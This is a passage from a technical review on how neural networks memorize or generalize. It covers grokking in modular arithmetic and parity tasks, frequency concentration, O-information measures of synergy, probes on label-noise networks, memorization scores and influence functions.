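The memorized solution is less like a plain table than the calculation above assumes. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in training a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons to add modulo 23, using 75% of the pairs.

During memorization, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs and about 70% on the test pairs, but it had not learned to add. It gave the right answer to a test pair such as 3 + 8 if the swapped pair, 8 + 3, was in the training data, and failed on all other test pairs. The training data contained 75% of all pairs, including the swapped versions of about 72% of the test pairs, so swapping explains nearly the whole test score. The network gives the same answer for both orders because its design adds the representations of the two numbers.

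The network first mastered the training pairs that it had seen in both orders, while its accuracy on pairs seen in only one order fell to zero. It memorized the one-order pairs afterwards, so even its memorization did not treat each pair separately.

In the next stage, the weights kept growing, but weight decay pruned the weaker frequencies in each neuron and the test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss was so small that weight decay dominated, and the last errors disappeared slowly. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the test loss did not fall sharply until the final cleanup.

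He, Wang and colleagues call the memorized solution a "perturbed Fourier solution". By the end of memorization, most neurons already had one frequency stronger than the others, with noise at the rest. Removing the strongest frequencies from such a network would damage its memorized answers too, so excluded loss would overstate how much of its performance comes from a rule. This was probably a smaller problem in Nanda and colleagues' own network, because excluded loss fell together with training loss during memorization.

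A rule can also use many frequencies. When He, Wang and colleagues trained their network on all pairs, each neuron settled on a single frequency, but the 512 neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies. In a constructed network with 128 neurons, using only one frequency gave a loss of 1.64, while using all 11 gave practically zero. In these wide networks, the rule shows up as each neuron's concentration on a single frequency, which someone who looked only at the frequencies in the final output could miss.

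The degree of concentration also varies between networks. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that, after grokking, the five strongest frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the strength of the number representations in a transformer, but only about 75% in two simpler networks that had also learned to add. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), concentration rose slowly at first, faster around the time of grokking, and continued to rise after the test score had reached 100%. It would therefore be hard to choose a level of concentration at which a network stops memorizing.

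Other studies disagree about how early networks learn that order doesn't matter in addition. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained transformers on modular addition and division. Before grokking, accuracy on new additions matched the share of test pairs whose swapped version was in the training set. For division, where swapping changes the answer, accuracy was near zero. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) concludes instead that standard training does not teach this property before grokking, and *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes networks learning such symmetries after memorization. The studies used different networks and training sets, and the effect of swapping is easier to detect with a large training set, which contains the swapped version of more test pairs.

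### The order in which we list the numbers

Whether a rule looks concentrated also depends on the basis. Multiplication modulo a prime number can be turned into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, and get the fifth power, which is 5. This is correct because 12 is 5 modulo 7. If a network multiplies like this, its activity forms regular waves when we list the numbers by exponent but looks scrambled when we list them in the usual order.

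Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measured how many hidden neurons shared the same strongest wave when the numbers were listed in the usual order, by exponent, and in random orders, using the same recorded activity each time. In all 60 networks, the measure reached a fixed threshold first when the numbers were listed by exponent. For multiplication modulo 97, the measure had to stay above the threshold for 500 steps to count as reaching it. With the usual order, it never did so in 9 of 20 networks, although all 20 had learned to multiply.

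The fixed threshold favored the exponents, because even untrained networks scored higher with that list. When Sivasankar instead required the same rise from each starting level, the exponents still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every modulus.

Sivasankar also warns against overinterpreting a signal that comes before grokking. Memorization came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and on average it did so by a longer time than the wave signal did. A measure could therefore rise before grokking simply because the network had finished memorizing. Partly for this reason, Sivasankar withdrew the claims about cause and prediction made in an earlier version of the paper.

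### A rule that needs three bits at once

When a network learns to add two numbers, the rule and the stored pairs are interactions of the same order. Parity is a more direct test of the memorization proposal because its rule is an interaction among all the relevant bits. Merrill and colleagues used strings of 40 bits, each +1 or −1, in which the correct answer is the product of three bits. Nothing in the input marks these three bits, and no single bit or pair of bits gives any information about the answer.

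The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 such strings. As in the addition experiments, the network fitted the training strings long before its accuracy on new ones jumped from chance to 100%. To see how many neurons the network used, they removed neurons, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, as long as all its predictions stayed the same.

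Before grokking, a large part of the network was needed to reproduce the full network's predictions. Afterwards, six neurons were enough in three of the five runs, and eight in the other two. Shortly before grokking, the incoming weights of these few neurons began to grow quickly, while those of the others decayed. After grokking, the predictions of the remaining neurons matched those of the few less and less. Merrill and colleagues interpret this as a competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one.

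The sparse subnetwork's size, six or eight neurons, suggests how it works. Three bits have eight combinations, and eight neurons can compute their parity if each recognizes one combination. Merrill and colleagues also found a variant that needs only six. They inferred the method from the number of neurons and did not trace it in the trained networks, but it is plausible, and it complicates the contrast between lookups and rules. An eight-neuron network of this kind is a lookup table, but it is also a rule because it covers every combination of the three bits that matter, and it works for all 2^40 strings because it ignores the other 37 bits.

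Merrill and colleagues write that the network before grokking is "not exactly memorizing". Their evidence is its above-chance accuracy on new additions, which they explain by swapping. On the parity task, accuracy on new strings stayed near chance, so the dense subnetwork there may have been much closer to pure memorization.

A network can also make progress on parity while its accuracy stays flat. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) found that training gradually strengthens the right combination of bits during this time, and that networks do not find it by random search.

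The rule in these experiments involves three of 40 bits, so it is low-order by the standards of the overfitting studies. If the network's early solution depends on many bits, learning the rule would lower the order of its interactions, as the proposal predicts. A rule that needs every bit would be a better test.

### A rule that needs all ten bits

Zhou, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network*, trained networks to compute the parity of ten-bit strings, using 20%, 50% or 80% of the 1,024 possible strings as training data. In each case, the training loss fell before the test loss, and the delay was longer with fewer training strings.

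Zhou and colleagues measured frequency in the ordinary sense, along the direction in which all ten bits change together. A low frequency means the answer changes slowly as the number of −1s in the string increases. The parity of ten bits flips every time this number increases by one, so its true spectrum is concentrated at the highest frequency, with almost nothing at low ones.

The spectrum of a training subset contains low frequencies that are absent from the full data, and these are stronger in smaller subsets. When trained on half of the strings, the network learned these false low frequencies first, and its test loss rose. It then learned the high frequency, the false ones faded, and its test errors fell to zero.

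The same thing happens with Fourier degree, which Zhou and colleagues did not measure. Over all 1,024 strings, the parity of all ten bits has no correlation with the parity of any smaller set of them. Chance correlations do appear in random samples, with a typical size of 0.03 in half of the strings and 0.06 in a fifth. They are small but numerous. When the training set is a random half of the strings, a combination of parities of at most five bits can generally fit every training answer exactly and still be useless on the other half.

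So the network could have fitted its data with lower-degree patterns, but it still learned the ten-bit rule. This differs from the low-degree preference that Abbe and colleagues predicted, though their training sets left out all strings with a certain pattern rather than a random half of all strings. The network may also have found a simple way to compute this parity, since counting the −1s is enough.

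The false frequencies can also be high ones. Zhou and colleagues showed this by training networks with very large starting weights on 1,000 handwritten digits. Networks usually learn low frequencies first, but large starting weights reverse this order. Low frequencies dominate the digit data, so the high frequencies that the networks used to fit the training images did not help on new images, and test accuracy lagged. With ordinary starting weights, training and test accuracy rose together. In both tasks, generalization was late because the network first learned frequencies that mattered in its training sample but not in the full data.

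### A transformer with 11,856 weights

Most of these studies analyze a few runs in detail. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, instead trained a tiny transformer hundreds of times. It has 11,856 weights and learned sums of single digits, such as 7 + 5 modulo 10, written as text. Because the model is so small, Ootani could record its output for every possible input.

To compare memorizing and generalizing solutions, Ootani trained 42 copies to add modulo 7 and 42 to add modulo 10. The training settings were the same for each group, but only some copies generalized. Ootani then measured how periodic each copy's output was, meaning the extent to which a single frequency accounted for the correct answer's score across all pairs.

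| | Modulo 7 | Modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that generalized | 39 | 5 |
| Copies that did not | 3 | 37 |
| Correlation between periodicity and accuracy on new pairs | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.08 to 0.61 | 0.43 to 0.80 |

The copies with more periodic outputs were better at new pairs, but each correlation depends heavily on a few copies in the smaller group. Ootani also points out that the result is partly true by definition. The correct answers form a periodic pattern, so a copy that gets them all right will have a nearly periodic output, however it computes them. The measure also needs the outputs for the unseen pairs, and anyone who has those could check directly whether the answers are right.

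Measuring the weights would avoid this circularity. Nanda and colleagues' network represents numbers using sines and cosines at a few frequencies, which place the numbers on circles. Ootani did not find this pattern. A copy's accuracy on new pairs was almost unrelated to how concentrated its digit representations were on a few frequencies. The model represents each digit with only 16 numbers, which may be too few for the pattern, or it may add by another method. A memorization test based on circles would have failed to identify the copies that had learned to add.

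Ootani also found a copy of the model that behaved almost exactly like the table in the first section of this report. The larger task was to compute *a* · *b* + *c* · *d* modulo 10, with one copy doing the multiplications and another the addition. The adding copy had trained on 80 of the 100 pairs of digits. In one run, accuracy was 0.97 when the addition step involved a pair from the training data and 0.10 (chance) when it did not. If this copy had been able to swap the digits, it would have scored much higher on new pairs. In another run, the two figures were 0.98 and 0.99, so that copy had learned to add.

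With suitable weight decay, the combined system still passed Ootani's threshold of 70% on new problems in all ten runs, averaging 89%. Most of these problems were new only as a whole, since their intermediate steps were usually among the pairs that the copies had stored, so even a system with a memorizing adder could pass.

A single run proves little, because small rounding differences can change the outcome. Ootani trained the model on 300 different random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, once with one processor thread and once with four. The number of threads changes only the order in which the computer adds long lists of numbers, and so how it rounds the results. This changed whether the model generalized for 49 of the 300 seeds. With one seed, the best accuracy on new pairs fell from 0.80 to 0, and with another it rose from 0.25 to 1. The total number of runs that generalized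 was similar, at 74 in one setting and 81 in the other. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed 19 of 100 outcomes.

Three of Ootani's early single-run findings disappeared when the runs were repeated with many seeds. This is another reason to repeat the comparison-network tests with several networks for each dataset. Rounding alone can determine whether a small network memorizes or generalizes, though larger networks may be less sensitive to it.

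### Concentration and order

In grokking experiments, as in the overfitting experiments, networks seem to store exceptions in a more scattered form than rules. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) is the closest link between the two because it adds wrong labels to modular addition. One of its networks fitted the wrong sums and still answered nearly all new pairs correctly. The researchers then removed its neurons one at a time. When they started with the neurons whose weights were spread over many frequencies, the network lost the memorized wrong sums but stayed accurate on new pairs. When they started with the neurons whose weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, it kept the memorized sums but lost the ability to answer new pairs.

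This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because removing one kind of neuron removed one kind of answer. It also shows that a network can keep memorized answers after it has learned the rule. Leon describes a similar case in a different task. The network first fitted all its labels, including wrong ones, and later classified new cases well while still giving the wrong answers it had memorized.

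The two groups of experiments gave conflicting results about what makes a computation generalize. Deng and colleagues linked low-order interactions (in their sense of the term) to better generalization. In the ten-bit parity task, however, the low-frequency patterns arose by chance in the training sample, and the rule was the highest-order pattern possible. A network that computes this parity exactly has about 79% of its AND strength at orders six to ten. A test that treats high order as a sign of memorization would therefore flag the network just when it had stopped memorizing.

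Differences between the tasks explain much of this conflict. In a photograph, a few patches often reveal the class, so a network that relies on low-order effects has usually found something useful. Parity has no such clues, because the answer depends on all the relevant bits together. Low-order effects are therefore a sign of generalization only when the rule itself is low-order, and we rarely know whether that is true for a real exam question.

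Concentration on a few terms fits both groups of experiments better than low degree does. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) supports a role for both properties. Its upper bound on the gap between training and test performance grows with the number of Fourier terms and with the cube of their degree. But researchers found the right basis for these tasks because they already knew the rule, and measuring concentration can't detect a single memorized example.

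No published study seems to track AND interactions through grokking. Zhang and colleagues came closest by following AND and OR interactions while an image network overfitted, which is the opposite change. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) follows joint effects through grokking, but among neurons instead of input features.

Such a study would take little computation, because ten-bit parity has only 1,024 inputs and researchers could calculate every AND interaction at each stage of training without sampling. If the network learns the rule, its AND interactions should become more numerous and higher in order, because parity uses all of them. If another network learns the parity of three bits out of 40, and the ten bits selected for masking include those three, at most seven interactions should remain, all of order three or lower.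 Both networks would have gone from memorizing to generalizing, so if their interactions moved in opposite directions, the order of the interactions would reflect the kind of rule and not whether the network had learned one.

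## Measurements inside the network

Masking shows how a network's output depends on parts of its input. Researchers can also study how the network's neurons behave jointly. They run the network on many unmasked inputs, record how strongly each neuron responds to each input, and measure how much information the responses of some neurons provide about those of others. Researchers call both interactions between input features and joint effects among neurons "higher-order", but a network can have one without the other.

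### Synergy and redundancy

Suppose you toss two coins, write down 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and add a third digit that is 1 if exactly one of the first two digits is 1, and 0 otherwise. This rule, the parity of two bits, is called *exclusive-or*. No single digit gives any information about either of the others, but any two determine the third. The three digits therefore have *synergy*, which means they jointly carry information that no smaller group carries. If you instead write the first coin's result three times, the digits are *redundant*, because each contains the same information.

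Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, proposed a single number for the balance between the two, the *O-information*. It is based on entropy, *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two independent coins have 2 bits. For *n* variables, the O-information is

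Ω = (*n* − 2) · *H*(*X*) + Σ_*j* [*H*(*X_j*) − *H*(*X*_{−*j*})]

where *H*(*X*) is the entropy of all the variables together and *X*_{−*j*} stands for all of them except *X_j*. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does.

In the exclusive-or example, the three digits together have an entropy of 2 bits, as does each pair, and each single digit has 1 bit. The O-information is 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1 bit. For three copies of one coin, all these entropies are 1 bit, so the O-information is 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1 bit. The O-information of two variables is always 0, so it only measures effects beyond pairs.

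Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the O-information gives only the net balance between redundancy and synergy. Suppose each of three neurons carries one digit of an exclusive-or and a copy of the same separate coin toss. The exclusive-or contributes −1 and the shared coin toss contributes +1, so the O-information is 0, the same as for three unrelated neurons.

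### Synergy during grokking

In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo used this measure to follow a network through grokking. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 250 neurons on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 97, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

The 250 neurons have too many possible subsets to search, so the researchers first sorted the neurons into ten clusters with similar responses and treated each cluster as one variable. Ten variables have only 968 subsets with three or more members. At each stage of training, the researchers searched for the subsets with the lowest and highest O-information. They used the lowest value as the measure of synergy and the highest as the measure of redundancy, then rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1.

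With strong weight decay, synergy peaked before the network generalized, then fell while accuracy on new pairs improved. The researchers suggest that the network first combines many features into a general solution and then drops unnecessary combinations.

With weak weight decay, synergy rose twice. The first rise coincided with a peak in the test loss, and both synergy and redundancy then fell. The researchers interpret this as overfitting. Synergy later rose again, and accuracy on new pairs improved only as synergy fell for the second time. So rising synergy was not always followed directly by generalization.

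Clauw and colleagues also suggest that an early peak in synergy could predict whether a network will grok. The peak appeared at the two weight decay settings that led to grokking, 0.1 and 2, while synergy stayed lower at 10 and 50, where networks did not grok. They say that confirming this would take more models and statistical tests.

The networks that failed may also be a poor comparison. At the learning rate in these experiments, the usual version of the training method shrinks every weight by 30% at each step when weight decay is 10. Such a network may be unable to learn much. The early peak might then distinguish networks that learn from networks that don't, which is much easier than distinguishing networks that will later generalize from those that will only memorize.

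To test whether the synergistic neurons cause generalization, the researchers trained them alone, with all other neurons set to zero. With strong weight decay, this smaller network grokked sooner than the full one. But the remaining neurons, trained without the synergistic ones, did not do much worse. The researchers call these findings preliminary and say they need a better way to choose the clusters. They also note that they studied only a very simple network and task, and that their training method may have influenced the results.

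Another difficulty is that the method for estimating entropy uses only the correlations between pairs of variables, after reshaping each variable's values into a bell curve. Every pair is uncorrelated in an exclusive-or, so the method would give an O-information of 0 instead of −1.

*Statistical Dark Matter* (Liardi, Rosas, Marinazzo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is general. The researchers generated data with complicated joint structure and fitted models to it that contain only pairwise relationships. The models reproduced the averages and correlations almost exactly but consistently had too little synergy, and the error grew with the number of variables. The grokking study may therefore have missed much of the synergy in its network, including the kind that best fits the term "synergy".

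Liardi and colleagues also found that synergy usually exceeds redundancy in large random systems. Among randomly generated bell-curve distributions with eight variables, fewer than one in a thousand had more redundancy than synergy. They don't know whether real systems are similar, but a negative O-information doesn't prove that a system does anything sophisticated.

### A study with the opposite sign

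Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) reported in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class* that generalization came with *redundancy*. They used a tensor network, a model borrowed from quantum physics that represents a very large table of numbers as a chain of small tables. One copy learned to tell dresses, sneakers and bags apart in 6-by-6-pixel images, and another learned to recognize cropland, olive trees and grapevines in satellite data.

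In the clothing model, the O-information of the three output scores, one per class, jumped from negative to positive at about the time when test accuracy improved. In the satellite model, which overfitted, the O-information of the output scores rose but stayed negative.

The clothing model is a doubtful case of grokking. Its training accuracy levelled off near 70%, so it never fitted its training data, and it recognized fewer than 10% of the bags in the test pictures. The two models also learned from very different data, and this could explain the difference between them, rather than memorization.

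It is also unclear why good classification should make the three scores redundant. A perfect classifier for three equally common classes might give the correct class a score of 1 and the others 0. Across many pictures, each score would have an entropy of 0.92 bits, while each pair and all three together would have 1.58 bits. The O-information would be 1.58 + 3 × (0.92 − 1.58), or about −0.4 bits, so this perfect classifier would look overfitted by the rule Pomarico and colleagues suggest.

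Their result is compatible with the one for modular addition, because they measured output scores, while Clauw and colleagues measured clusters of hidden neurons. But together, the two studies make it hard to treat either sign of the O-information as a general indicator of generalization.

### Why neurons and inputs can disagree

The overfitting experiments linked high-order interactions to memorization, while the modular addition study linked synergy to the approach of generalization. These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different quantities on different variables. The overfitting experiments used the network's output for masked versions of one input, while the modular addition study used the responses of several neurons over many inputs.

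Two tiny networks show how much the measures can differ. Both take two independent bits, *a* and *b*, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Masking a bit sets it to 0.

| Hidden neurons | Output | Highest order of input interaction | O-information of the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* | *a* + *b* | one | −0.5 bits |
| three copies of *a* · *b* | *a* · *b* | two | +0.8 bits |

The network with synergy among its neurons has no joint effects between its inputs, since each bit adds to the output separately. The other network's output depends on both bits together, but its neurons are entirely redundant. Similarly, a network could store a photograph with several identical neurons that respond only when every patch is visible. It would have a very high-order input interaction but no synergy among those neurons.

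Synergy among neurons is also weak evidence about how they influence each other. In *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, a review of research on physical, biological and social systems, Pérez-Reche (2026) warns that synergy does not imply a higher-order mechanism. One example is a triangle of three magnets that can each point up or down. The magnets show synergy even though they interact only in pairs. Each pair tends to point in opposite directions, but at least two of the three must always point the same way.

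If the tendency is strong enough, the three magnets never all point the same way, and the six remaining arrangements are equally likely. The O-information is then about −0.17 bits, so synergy dominates even though the magnets influence each other only in pairs. An unmeasured shared influence can also create joint patterns among variables that do not act on each other.

Pérez-Reche concludes that observations cannot identify the mechanism without further assumptions, sufficiently detailed data on how the system changes over time, or interventions. Interventions are unusually easy in neural networks because researchers can switch off any part and run the network again. In an experiment on language models that Riedl and Rosas describe, researchers measured how pairs of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, jointly predict their own later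 activity. Synergy was highest in the middle layers and absent from untrained networks. Switching off the synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than switching off the redundant ones.

That is evidence that those heads matter for difficult tasks, but it does not show whether they apply rules or combine stored facts. A measure based on pairs can also miss synergy that appears only in larger groups.

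### Reading true labels from networks that fitted false ones

Interventions and other direct tests have been more informative about the separate question of whether a network that has memorized many answers can also contain a rule. Ketha and Ramaswamy found that the inner layers of networks trained on partly shuffled labels often predict true labels better than the networks' own outputs.

One measurement uses a *probe*, a simple classifier that works on the activity of one layer. For each class, the probe takes the layer's activity on all training images with that label, including mislabelled ones, and finds the main directions in which that activity varies. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions are closest to the image's activity.

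The heaviest partial shuffling changed about 72% of the training labels. One network trained on handwritten digits with these labels classified 34% of new images correctly. The probe, which used only the same corrupted labels, reached more than 80% on the network's later layers. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, the figures were 25% and about 75%.

Ketha and Ramaswamy say it is largely unclear why the probe works so well, but it probably helps that the correct digit is still the most common one in each class. After this much shuffling among ten equally common classes, 28% of the images labelled "3" still show a 3, while each other digit makes up 8%. A probe that summarizes the whole class can pick up the most common digit, whereas the network had to fit every label separately, including the wrong ones.

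The probe may therefore do some of the generalizing itself. When Ketha and Ramaswamy randomized *all* the labels, the digit network performed at chance, but a probe built with the true labels on the network's last hidden layer reached 95% accuracy. The network could not have learned the true classes from random labels, so this accuracy must come from the labels given to the probe and from information about the images that the network had preserved.

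The reverse experiment used networks trained on true labels and probes built with shuffled ones. Some of these probes reproduced the training images' shuffled labels with high accuracy, although the networks had not been trained on those labels. So a successful probe shows that a layer keeps information that could support an answer, but not that the network learned the answer or uses it.

There is some evidence that the networks did more than copy the image. Probes often did better on later layers than on the original pixels, which suggests that training made the true classes easier to separate. Ketha and Ramaswamy used the probe's predictions to relabel the training images and trained the networks a little more. This considerably improved some networks' accuracy on new images, but others hardly changed or got worse.

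### Extracting a rule from the weights

*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) provides stronger evidence because its main method uses no labels after training. Liu and Lu trained networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 113, using half of the possible pairs, and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with wrong ones. At 80%, the training data contained about 1,280 correct sums and 5,110 wrong ones.

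Networks can add using waves, as in the grokking experiments, and a neuron that helps compute the rule should have one dominant frequency. Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in each neuron's outgoing weights, kept that frequency in its incoming and outgoing weights, and deleted everything else. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered network was almost perfect on new pairs, while the original network did badly. A network built from the deleted parts kept much of the ability to reproduce the wrong answers but did poorly on new pairs.

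For addition, the starting points (phases) of the two incoming waves must add up to that of the outgoing wave. Waves with random phases would not add correctly. In the trained networks, the phases approximately satisfied this condition. The filter does not change the phases, so the networks must have learned this relation from the data rather than getting it from the filter.

Liu and Lu also replaced the function that turns each neuron's input into its response with another, such as squaring, while keeping all the frequencies. Accuracy on new pairs stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the memorized wrong answers fell. The rule seems to keep working after a change that disrupts the stored answers, perhaps because those answers depend more on the function's exact shape.

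Liu and Lu ranked neurons by how periodic they were, or by how strongly they could affect the output, and kept only the highest-ranked ones. This helped when few labels were wrong, but much less than filtering did. Filtering the selected neurons also gave worse results than filtering the full network. The rule is therefore spread over many neurons that also help to store wrong answers.

The neurons in *To grok or not to grok* separated more cleanly into those that stored memorized answers and those that computed the rule. The two results may differ simply because the amounts of label noise differed. A network that stores thousands of wrong answers may have few neurons left for the rule alone.

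The filter only works if researchers already know that the rule consists of waves, a serious limitation that Liu and Lu acknowledge. The two filtered networks also don't add up to the original one, because each neuron responds nonlinearly to its total input. The method shows that the network contains the rule, but it can't divide a particular answer exactly into a remembered part and a calculated part.

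Early in their training runs, accuracy rose faster on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, including with handwritten digits. This also complicates the idea that networks learn rules first and exceptions later. Liu and Lu attribute the result to using all the training examples at every step, which can give mislabelled examples more influence. Bhattamishra and colleagues saw the opposite order in transformers, so when a network learns an answer doesn't reliably show how it produces that answer.

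### Storing examples or features

In an earlier study, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) showed how storage and generalization can compete for the same space in a very small model. They trained the model to compress lists of 10,000 numbers into two numbers and then reconstruct the lists. Each of the 10,000 numbers is a feature, and on average only ten are active in any example.

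Two numbers define a point on a plane, so the researchers could plot what the network had learned. With few training examples, the network placed the *examples* at the corners of a regular polygon. It could reproduce each one but had learned nothing useful about new lists. With many examples, it placed five *features* at the corners of a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. With training sets of intermediate size, the plots were messy, and the test loss was higher than with either small or large sets.

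In a comment published with the study, Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, tested what happens when some examples occur more than once. With 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times, the network gave the repeated example its own corner alongside four features, in place of the fifth feature. Examples that appeared two or three times did not have this effect.

So even a network with two hidden units can hold a memorized case and general features together. Henighan and colleagues did not claim that large networks work this way, and they expected their account of memorization to be too simple. Still, their results give a reason not to look for memorization in the complexity of a representation, since the network that had stored its examples looked chaotic when plotted by feature but formed a neat polygon when plotted by example.

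### Models and single answers

Liu and Lu's network both memorized and generalized. It reproduces wrong sums that it can only have taken from its training data, and its weights also contain a rule that gives the right answer for nearly every pair. A score for the whole network, such as its average synergy or interaction order, would mix the two in proportions that depend on which inputs the researcher used.

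Researchers can instead ask how many of a network's correct answers on a particular test depend on its having seen the test items. Each test has a definite count, though the same network could have a very different count on another test. To find it, researchers must judge each answer rather than the model as a whole.

Even when a network uses both a general rule and a stored copy of a training case, it can be clear whether its answer depends on having seen that case. Suppose that, for a correctly labelled training pair, the rule adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a stored copy adds another 2, while no wrong answer scores above 1. If that pair were left out of the training data and the rule stayed the same, the right answer would still score highest, with 3. Finding the copy in the weights would therefore show that the network had stored the case, but not that its answer depended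 on the copy.

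## Evidence from training data

Researchers can check whether a network's answer depends on a training case by retraining the network without that case. For models too large to retrain, they have developed estimates that need less computation. These methods do not use interactions between input features, so they could provide an independent check on whether high-order interactions are a sign of memorized answers.

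### Training with and without an example

For a training example *i* with input *x_i* and label *y_i*, the memorization score that Feldman and Zhang used in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* is

mem(*i*) = P(*h*(*x_i*) = *y_i*, training on *S*) − P(*h*(*x_i*) = *y_i*, training on *S* without *i*)

where *S* is the training set and *h* is the trained network. The score uses probabilities because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights.

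Suppose 980 of 1,000 networks label an odd-looking chair correctly after training with it, and 230 of 1,000 do so after training without it. The chair's score is 0.98 − 0.23 = 0.75. For an ordinary chair, the two numbers might be 990 and 985, which gives a score of 0.005. The score describes the example and the training method, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular network that trained with the odd chair and labels it correctly needed to see it.

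Removing examples one at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so every network provided evidence about every image. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. For any given image, about 2,800 networks were trained with it and 1,200 without it, so random errors in the scores are typically below 0.02.

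Training only the last layer on each subset, while keeping the inner layers from a network that had seen all the images, was 720 times faster than full retraining. But only 38 images scored above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. Most of the memorization had evidently already happened in the inner layers.

The score can miss memorization of examples that occur more than once in the training data. Suppose the data contain two copies of a photograph, and a network gets it right if it has seen at least one of them and wrong otherwise. Removing one copy doesn't change the network's answer, so both copies have a score of zero. If the networks are instead trained on random 70% subsets of the data, each copy has a score of 0.3, because 30% of the networks that lack one copy also lack the other. With five copies, the score is 0.3^4, or less than 0.01. To detect this memorization,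 researchers have to remove all the copies together.

### Memorized examples that help with new ones

About 32% of ImageNet training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The memorized images were therefore more useful than average for classifying new images.

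To see where this benefit came from, Feldman and Zhang calculated how much each training image raised the chance of a right answer on each test image. In CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised this chance by at least 15 percentage points for a test image of the same class. These pairs included 888 different test images, 774 of which depended this strongly on only one training image.

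When the researchers removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%. This accounted for nearly all of the drop on the full test set, from 76.1% to 73.5%. The strongest effects, above 40 percentage points, almost always involved near-copies or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of those pairs showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

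A network can thus memorize an image and also use it to classify a few similar ones, which a plain lookup could not do. Dependence on one training example is therefore an unreliable label for lookup, because it shows where the network got an answer but not how widely the network can apply what it learned from that example.

### Influence functions

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) gives the same score for language models, with accuracy on a piece of text in place of the chance of a correct label. Nobody can train thousands of copies of a large language model, however, so researchers usually estimate the effect of a training example from a single trained model. The influence of an example *z* on an output *f* is

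influence = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

where *θ* stands for the model's weights and *L* is the loss. Reading from right to left, the first gradient describes how the loss on *z* changes with each weight. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse gives the shift in the weights if *z* counted slightly more in training, and this shift is larger in directions where the other examples resist it less. The last gradient converts the shift into a change in the output.

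Suppose a model has one weight, *θ*, which learns the average of 1, 2 and 6 and settles at 3. With a loss of (*θ* − *z*)²/2 for each example *z*, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so that example's influence on the weight is +3. Removing it reduces its share of the training loss from 1/3 to 0, so the formula predicts that the weight will fall by 1, to 2. The true average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The formula extrapolates from a tiny change, so it works better when each example is a small part of the data.

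For a model with billions of weights, the Hessian is too large to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the calculation possible for models of up to 52 billion weights with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's part of the Hessian using two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have a million each. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers and searched only a sample of the training data.

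The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large models. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret influence as how much the output would change if the model trained a little more on a given example while its weights and other outputs stayed close to their current values. They checked their estimates against this quantity, not against full retraining. They expect the method to miss large reorganizations inside a network, such as those in grokking.

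### Facts and procedures in language models

Grosse and colleagues tested whether their method could find memorized text by giving models the beginnings of six famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address. For each one, the 100 most influential training sequences all contained nearly the same text as the passage. For ordinary answers from an AI assistant, they found no clear copying, and influence was spread over many sequences. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question.

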